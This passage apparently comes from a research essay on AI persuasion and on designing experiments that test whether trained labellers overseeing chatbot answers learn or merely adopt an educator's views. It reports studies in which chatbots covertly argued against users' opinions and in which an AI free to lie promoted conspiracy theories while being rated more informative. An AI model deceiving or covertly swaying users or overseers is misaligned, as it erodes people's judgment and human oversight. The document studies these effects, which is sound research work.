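How people come to hear arguments greatly affects how much those arguments persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion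 by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

People may seldom have raised the subject with the covert chatbot, so this does not show that a covert argument is weaker than an open one. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument. But an overseer's job may require her to sit through an AI system's arguments. A labeller who questions a system for 15 minutes about one medical answer is in a situation much closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of passing remarks.

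### Did the persuaded know more that was true?

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they felt they had learned, but their main results don't include a quiz on what people knew. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to people's sense of having learned, and about as closely linked to changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

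Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful in principle, but a conversation with 37 claims in about 14 minutes presents one roughly every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to inspect the reasons.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), an experiment on household spending, did test understanding. Some of its roughly 4,000 American participants talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, and the assistant usually advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts and their uncertainty stayed largely the same. They seem to have adopted a recommendation without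 learning the economics behind it. That may be sensible for someone managing a household budget, but a labeller who did the same could not serve as a check on the assistant.

But facts do matter to persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. So people respond to what looks like evidence, as learning requires, but they may respond the same way when the evidence is false.

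In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could move average belief substantially in either direction. Compared with people who heard the case against the conspiracy, those who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

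When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it lost most of its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Since listeners hardly notice false claims, the instruction may have worked by limiting what the AI could say. Few accurate claims support a false conspiracy theory, whereas an ordinary policy question has true facts on both sides. Requiring an AI educator to be accurate should therefore protect people from plain falsehoods, but not from an accurate but one-sided case for higher taxes or looser regulation.

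People's beliefs about the teacher also affect how much they change their minds. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person was writing. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The AI had the same instructions in both cases, so the larger change does not seem to come from learning more.

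Telling people what the AI is trying to do may make them more careful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded on all 60 policies tested when they first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and its exact instructions. The statistical method pulls the 60 estimates towards one another, so their agreement is less striking than it sounds. In *Just the Facts*, only telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The results may differ because people need to see the actual instructions, or because they guard their political views more than their beliefs about conspiracies. Neither result shows whether a warning helps people separate true claims from false ones, since people who are warned may just discount everything the AI says.

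According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI that argued against people's political views also made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, while an AI that argued in favour did not make them more confident. People who already felt sure may have had little room to become surer. Becoming less confident is an improvement only for people who were overconfident, and we can't tell who they were because political opinions can't be scored for accuracy.

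### Patterns that would separate learning from adoption

Organisers of deliberative polls could have supporters of a policy write one booklet and opponents write another, have the same fact-checkers approve both, and hand them out at random. Suppose average support starts at 50 out of 100. If it ends at 60 among readers of the supporters' booklet and 40 among readers of the opponents', the choice of facts has made a 20-point difference, even though every fact was correct. If both groups end at 60, it made no difference which booklet people read, and the rise must come from something the groups shared, such as facts that neither side could leave out or the discussion itself. A third group that held the discussion without a booklet would help show which.

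For judges, researchers would need more information about the disputed regulations, such as cost and benefit estimates from independent analysts who hadn't seen the judges' votes. A judge who had learned to weigh costs and benefits should vote against wasteful regulations more often after the course and against worthwhile ones less often. If her votes against both kinds rose by 16 points, she would have adopted her teachers' distrust of regulators without getting better at telling good regulations from bad. The comparison works only for cases that depend on costs and benefits, because a worthwhile regulation can still break the law.

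Experiments on AI persuasion would need few additions to test whether people learn from an AI or only adopt its conclusions. Hackenburg and colleagues' system fact-checked the claims persuaders made, so researchers could ask people a week later which of those claims were true. People who had learned would accept the accurate claims and reject the false ones more reliably than people who had never heard them. If they accepted both more readily, they would have picked up the AI's mistakes along with its facts, much as raters do when they copy an AI's label. Researchers could also have the same model argue for a policy with some people and against it with others, then show everyone the same new study of how the policy worked. People who had learned how to weigh evidence would move towards the study's result whichever side they had heard. People who had only adopted a conclusion would accept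 the study if it agreed with their AI and find fault with it if it didn't.

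## How should a study of trained AI overseers be designed?

None of the experiments described so far measured all four possible effects of a lesson: better verdicts, more similar verdicts, verdicts closer to the educator's, and greater confidence. Researchers could measure them all in one study by giving labellers different lessons and testing them on chatbot answers that specialists had already marked, including some that the educator misjudges.

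Most recent guidance on such studies comes from research on *human uplift*, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, notes that the field has no design standards for uplift studies and refers researchers to standards from medicine and the social sciences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has since proposed 33 guidelines, though nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues asked 16 people with experience of uplift studies what goes wrong in them.

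### Four groups and three tests

Suppose the company recruits labellers with no medical training and has each of them judge 40 chatbot answers to patients. For every answer they give a verdict and the probability that it is right. A computer then assigns them at random to one of four groups:

- no lesson, only a break
- a two-page lesson on treating burns
- the company doctor's two-page lesson on head injuries
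- a two-page lesson on head injuries by a rival doctor, who orders scans much more readily

Everyone then judges 40 new answers about head injuries, takes a knowledge test, and returns four weeks later to judge another 40. The first test comes before the random assignment because people who know their group may put in more or less effort.

The group with no lesson shows how much people improve through practice alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had no equivalent group that worked without the AI, so the improvement it found could have come from practice. Its 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancer, first with feedback, then with the predictions of an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time, and finally on their own. The researchers displayed the AI's predictions differently to each of three groups, and accuracy rose by 2.6 to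 3.8 percentage points in all of them.

Calibration improved only in the group that saw the AI's original, rather cautious probabilities. That group's average calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, while the error hardly changed in the groups that saw more extreme probabilities or only yes-or-no predictions. Practice cannot explain this difference. People in the group that improved had mostly learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and their accuracy rose no more than anyone else's.

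Practice doesn't always help. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people trying to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones were right 63.2 per cent of the time on their first five images and 64.2 per cent on their last five. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of practice on their own task.

The burns lesson is a control, because people who have just had a lesson on any subject may concentrate harder or feel surer. In most uplift studies, participants know whether they have an AI's help, and Paskov and colleagues report that participants' expectations of AI can affect the results. Expectations are easier to control in a study of lessons, because three of the four groups get a lesson and nobody has to tell them which one matters.

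The rival doctor's lesson shows whether labellers adopt the opinions of whoever taught them. They have done so if the labellers each doctor taught side with that doctor where the two disagree. If both lessons instead improve verdicts equally on every kind of answer, the doctors' opinions made little difference.

Labellers can spoil any of these comparisons by asking another chatbot about the answers. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit to cheating at the end and still get paid. Labellers who work together may also pass on what they learned, so the company could assign whole teams to a lesson, though it would then need more people.

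### Test answers and knowledge questions

Labellers who judged the same 40 answers twice might remember their first verdicts and stick to them, which would hide some of what they had learned. The computer should therefore draw each person's three sets at random from a pool of about 360 answers, so that hard ones are equally likely to appear before and after the lesson. A few extra answers could appear in both of the first two tests, so that researchers can compare how many people change their verdicts after the lesson with how many change them without one.

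The people who write the test should not see the lessons, and the doctors should not see the test. Otherwise a doctor could teach the points being tested, as may have happened by accident in the I-I-Eye experiment on jurors. Some test answers should concern head injuries that neither lesson covers, such as concussion in small children. If labellers improve only on the points in the lesson, they have learned a checklist, and if they become surer of their verdicts on the other injuries without becoming more accurate, the company has given them false confidence.

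A pilot should check that untaught labellers get about 70 per cent right, so that their scores have room both to rise and to fall. Half the answers should be bad, so that labellers can't raise their accuracy just by flagging more. Researchers can encourage honest probabilities by paying a bonus that depends on the Brier score, as was done in the experiment with blood cells.

The knowledge test comes after the verdicts because its questions could remind people what to look for. It needs enough hard questions to avoid the low ceiling of the seven-question test in Manchester. Researchers also have to allow for guessing. If a question has *m* options and people guess at random when they don't know the answer, a person who scores *s* knows a share

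k = (m × s − 1) / (m − 1)

A score of 70 per cent means a labeller knows about 60 per cent of the answers if each question has four options, but only about 40 per cent if it has two. These estimates are approximate because people can often rule out an option or two. A few questions should also ask about the doctors' mistakes, to show whether a labeller who repeats a mistake in her verdicts believes the false rule.

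### Planting mistakes in the lessons

Writing mistakes into the lessons is quicker than having both doctors judge the whole pool to find their natural mistakes, because good doctors make few. The company doctor's lesson would keep its omission about blood thinners, and the rival's might wrongly say that any adult who vomits even once needs a scan. Each lesson would contain four such mistakes, because a labeller who believes one false rule will probably misjudge every answer it applies to.

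Each mistake should affect equal numbers of good and bad answers. A labeller who believes the blood-thinner mistake will flag a good answer that sends the patient for a scan and pass a bad one that tells him to stay at home. If the test included only the good answers, a labeller who had only become more suspicious would appear to believe the mistake.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted mistakes to study 12 experts who rated teaching videos with an AI system's help. The researchers altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. They excluded 8 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or because nobody could verify the mistake from the video alone. For the other 26, they measured separately whether the experts disagreed with the false score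 and whether the experts moved their own ratings towards it. The experts' agreement ratings distinguished planted mistakes from correct scores with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77.

The design is sound, but two-point mistakes on a five-point scale may be easier to notice than the mistakes an AI makes naturally. Researchers studying labellers should include both kinds if they can find enough natural mistakes. They should also decide on any exclusions before labellers see the material, so that they can't drop a mistake because of how labellers responded to it.

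Planting medical mistakes raises an ethical problem because a labeller could act on one at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires approval from an ethics board and a debriefing whenever researchers deceive participants. Here the debriefing can't wait for the final test four weeks later. Researchers should explain each mistake as soon as the labeller finishes the knowledge test, and keep her away from real labelling work until they have done so. The final test then shows both whether the correction worked and how much of the sound teaching she remembers. If even a few hours of false belief seem too risky, researchers can invent a disease and teach its rules instead.

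### When experts disagree or nobody knows the answer

The specialists who mark the answers should work independently of the doctors and any AI system. For the teaching videos, a researcher set the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against these scores, but 0.85 against the average of experts who had not seen its output. Part of the gap may exist because the AI pointed out things the experts missed, but part may come from the AI's influence on the researcher's scores.

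Specialists will still disagree about some answers. Leaving those out would make the test unrealistically easy, and treating the majority as right would reward false certainty. Suppose six of ten specialists call an answer accurate. Under majority scoring, a labeller who is 95 per cent sure that it is accurate gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, while one who says 60 per cent gets 0.16. If researchers instead score each labeller against all ten specialists and take the average, the labeller who said 60 per cent does better:

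0.6 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24 (60 per cent sure)

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36 (95 per cent sure)

These answers should be analysed separately, because a high score on them shows only that a labeller knows how divided the profession is.

If nobody knows the correct answer, researchers can still measure agreement, confidence and movement towards each doctor's view, but they should not call any change an improvement. Sometimes the facts become known later, for instance when a scan shows whether a patient was bleeding. But a single scan that finds no bleeding doesn't prove that the advice to scan was wrong, so researchers would have to judge the advice over many similar patients.

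### How many labellers?

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect when there is none. A rule of thumb gives the number of independent judgments needed in each group:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

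Here *p* is the average of the two accuracies and *d* is the difference between them. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of z that correspond to the 5 per cent risk and 80 per cent power.) The company needs

16 × 0.725 × 0.275 / 0.05² ≈ 1,280

judgments in each group, or 2,560 for a comparison of two groups. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would quadruple the number.

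Suppose the company also asks whether the lesson helps new labellers 5 points more than experienced ones. Measuring this interaction means subtracting one difference from another, so four averages contribute random error instead of two, and each average uses a quarter of the judgments instead of half. With *N* judgments in total, the variance of a simple difference is 4p(1 − p)/N and that of the interaction is 16p(1 − p)/N. The company therefore needs four times as many judgments, about 10,240, to measure the interaction as precisely as a simple difference.

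These figures assume that every judgment is independent, as if each came from a different person. A careful labeller will do well on most of her 40 answers and a careless one badly, so 40 judgments from one person carry less information than 40 from different people. If each person gives *m* judgments, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ (rho), the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between people. The ten people who researched hard questions without an AI answer for Recchia and colleagues give a rough idea of its size. Their scores on 48 questions had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, nearly twice what luck alone would produce, which implies a ρ of about 0.05.

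| ρ | Judgments per group | Labellers per group, at 40 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 32 |
| 0.02 | about 2,280 | 57 |
| 0.05 | about 3,780 | 95 |
| 0.10 | about 6,270 | 157 |

Giving each labeller more answers helps little. If ρ is 0.05, doubling the test to 80 answers reduces the number of labellers needed per group only from 95 to 80, and even a much longer test could not bring it below 64. Adjusting for each person's score on a test before the lesson helps more, because it removes part of the difference between careful and careless labellers. Researchers might then need only about 51 per group.

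Two other considerations raise the number again. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting only a 0.5 per cent risk of a false finding for new claims, which requires about 70 per cent more judgments. Some labellers will also fail to return after four weeks. Groups of 150, or 600 labellers in all, leave room for both. That is large for the field, since the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000.

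Variation between answers is another reason to draw them from a large pool. In the online research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, questions varied about three times as much as people did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds). If all 600 labellers judged the same 40 answers, the lesson might happen to suit those 40, and adding more labellers would not reveal this.

### What different results would mean

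The table lists the main patterns that could emerge. Unless otherwise noted, each row compares labellers who had a head-injury lesson with those who had the burns lesson.

| Pattern | Likely conclusion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher d′, even where the educator is wrong | Better verdicts | Did they improve on cases the lesson left out? |
| Changed c, same d′ | More or less suspicion | Which costs more, a missed error or a false alarm? |
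| More accurate where the educator is right, less where wrong | Adoption of the educator's answers | Is the gain bigger than copying would give? |
| More accurate where the educator is right, unchanged where wrong | Learning, perhaps with some copying | Did the rival's pupils improve on those answers? |
| More agreement, same accuracy | Verdicts more alike, not better | Do labellers now share mistakes? |
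| More confidence, same verdicts | Surer only | Were they underconfident before? |
| More knowledge, same verdicts | Facts learned but not used | Did the test answers depend on those facts? |
| Equal gains in all four groups | Practice | Did people slow down and take more care? |
| Burns lesson beats no lesson | Attention or effort | Does the gain last four weeks? |

Real results will often match several rows. Suppose all four groups averaged 68 per cent on the first test and produced these invented results on the second. In each set of 40 answers, both doctors are right about 24, only the company doctor is wrong about 8, and only the rival is wrong about the remaining 8.

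| Lesson | Both doctors right | Company doctor wrong | Rival wrong | All 40 | Confidence | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 66% | 66% | 70.2% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Burns | 74% | 66% | 66% | 70.8% | 78% | 0.18 |
| Company doctor's | 86% | 46% | 78% | 76.4% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Rival's | 85% | 76% | 52% | 76.6% | 85% | 0.35 |

The company doctor's pupils improved by 8.4 points between the two tests. Labellers who had no lesson improved by 2.2 points, so some of that gain comes from practice. The fairest estimate of the lesson's effect is the pupils' 5.6-point lead over the burns group, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Every group flagged half the answers, so the lead doesn't come from flagging more or fewer of them.

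But where the company doctor was wrong, that doctor's pupils scored 20 points lower than the burns group, while the rival's pupils scored 10 points higher. Copying alone would explain the 20-point drop if the company doctor's pupils copied 30 per cent of the doctor's verdicts. That much copying would also have raised their overall accuracy from 70.8 to about 73.6 per cent. This increase is half of the lesson's apparent effect, and the other half looks like real learning. The split is an estimate, because some pupils may have learned enough to reject a mistake that others adopted.

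Agreement doubled only among people taught by the same doctor. On the 16 answers where the doctors disagreed, pupils of different doctors gave the same verdict about half the time, no more often than expected by chance.

Confidence rose too far among the company doctor's pupils, who were about 10 points too sure, compared with 3 points for labellers who had no lesson. The burns lesson raised confidence by 5 points without making verdicts noticeably better, so any lesson seems to make people surer. If everyone had stated their group's average confidence each time, the Brier score would have improved from 0.212 after the burns lesson to 0.190 after the company doctor's. A company that looked only at that score would miss both the adopted mistakes and the overconfidence.

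Overall accuracy on this test is also a poor guide to everyday work, because a fifth of the answers concerned the company doctor's mistakes. If only 5 per cent did, and the rest were like the answers both doctors get right, the pupils would score 84 per cent and the burns group about 74. The lesson would look even better, but labellers would still pass the doctor's mistakes on to the chatbot. The sensible response would be to correct the four mistakes, keep the lesson, and show labellers how often they are right when they say they are 86 per cent sure.

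### Cost and preregistration

The 600 labellers would give 72,000 verdicts. At 25 verdicts an hour, plus an hour per labeller for the lesson and knowledge test, the study would take about 3,500 hours and cost $52,000 at $15 an hour. Careful research costs far more. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes' work, and at that rate the verdicts would cost $1.26 million. If money is short, the company can drop the group with no lesson. It could then no longer separate the effect of practice from the effect of attention, but it could still tell whether a head-injury lesson was better than an equally long lesson on something else.

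*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether such large studies are worthwhile. After trying their protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. They argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The company does need one, because it has to decide whether to use the lesson. But description would still help, because the scores don't show whether labellers trusted the doctor or carefully applied a false rule. Researchers could find out by asking a few extra labellers to explain their reasoning aloud.

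With so many measures, researchers could easily pick one that improved and present it as what they had been looking for. They can prevent this by *preregistering* the study, which means publishing their plans before collecting data. The plan should name one main outcome, such as the difference in d′ between the company doctor's pupils and the burns group, and list the planted mistakes, the reasons for excluding participants and the date data collection ends. It should also commit the researchers to reporting missed errors and false alarms separately. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight should reduce the risks created by human intervention as well as those from the AI.

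The study by Recchia and colleagues shows why researchers should fix the end point in advance. They had planned from the start to recruit in two waves. The disadvantage of AI-written guidance was statistically significant in the first wave (p = 0.027) but not over both waves combined (p = 0.19). Researchers who could stop at any time might have published the first result as proof that guidance does harm.

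### From crowd workers to professionals and newer models

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but they may respond to a lesson differently from the professional labellers who do the job. Professionals may already know much of the material, so they would have less to gain from the lesson and would spot the doctor's mistakes more easily. The third wave of the DeepMind study suggests that raters' existing skill matters, since quotations from the AI's search no longer clearly helped once the raters had become better at the task.

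Crowd workers and professionals also differ in motivation. When Jain and colleagues offered crowd workers a bonus for accuracy, unassisted workers got 67 per cent right on the sentences the AI misjudged, compared with 61 per cent without a bonus. That difference was only just statistically significant, and their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. But if some crowd workers hold back effort without a bonus, a lesson that merely makes them try harder could look useful in the study and do nothing for well-paid professionals.

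Cost often decides who takes part. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run the full study with crowd workers and repeat the two most important groups, the company doctor's lesson and the burns lesson, with 50 professionals in each. That would measure the lesson's effect on professionals to within about 5 points, which is precise enough to confirm a gain of 10 points but not one of 5. It could not show that professionals benefit exactly as much as crowd workers.

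A lesson that helps labellers catch an old chatbot's obvious errors may not help them catch a current one's rare, subtle errors, so the test answers should come from the model the company is about to train. Labellers who see only one bad answer in fifty may also stop looking for errors, so part of the final test should contain bad answers at their real rate. That part would have so few bad answers that it could detect only a large drop in vigilance.

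If an AI system writes the lesson, researchers should save the text and give every labeller the same copy. Companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, so labellers who studied with it in March and in May might otherwise have learned from different versions of it. Researchers also can't rerun the study on the next model as they would an automated test. They need new labellers, because the original ones have already had the lesson and been told which parts of it were wrong.
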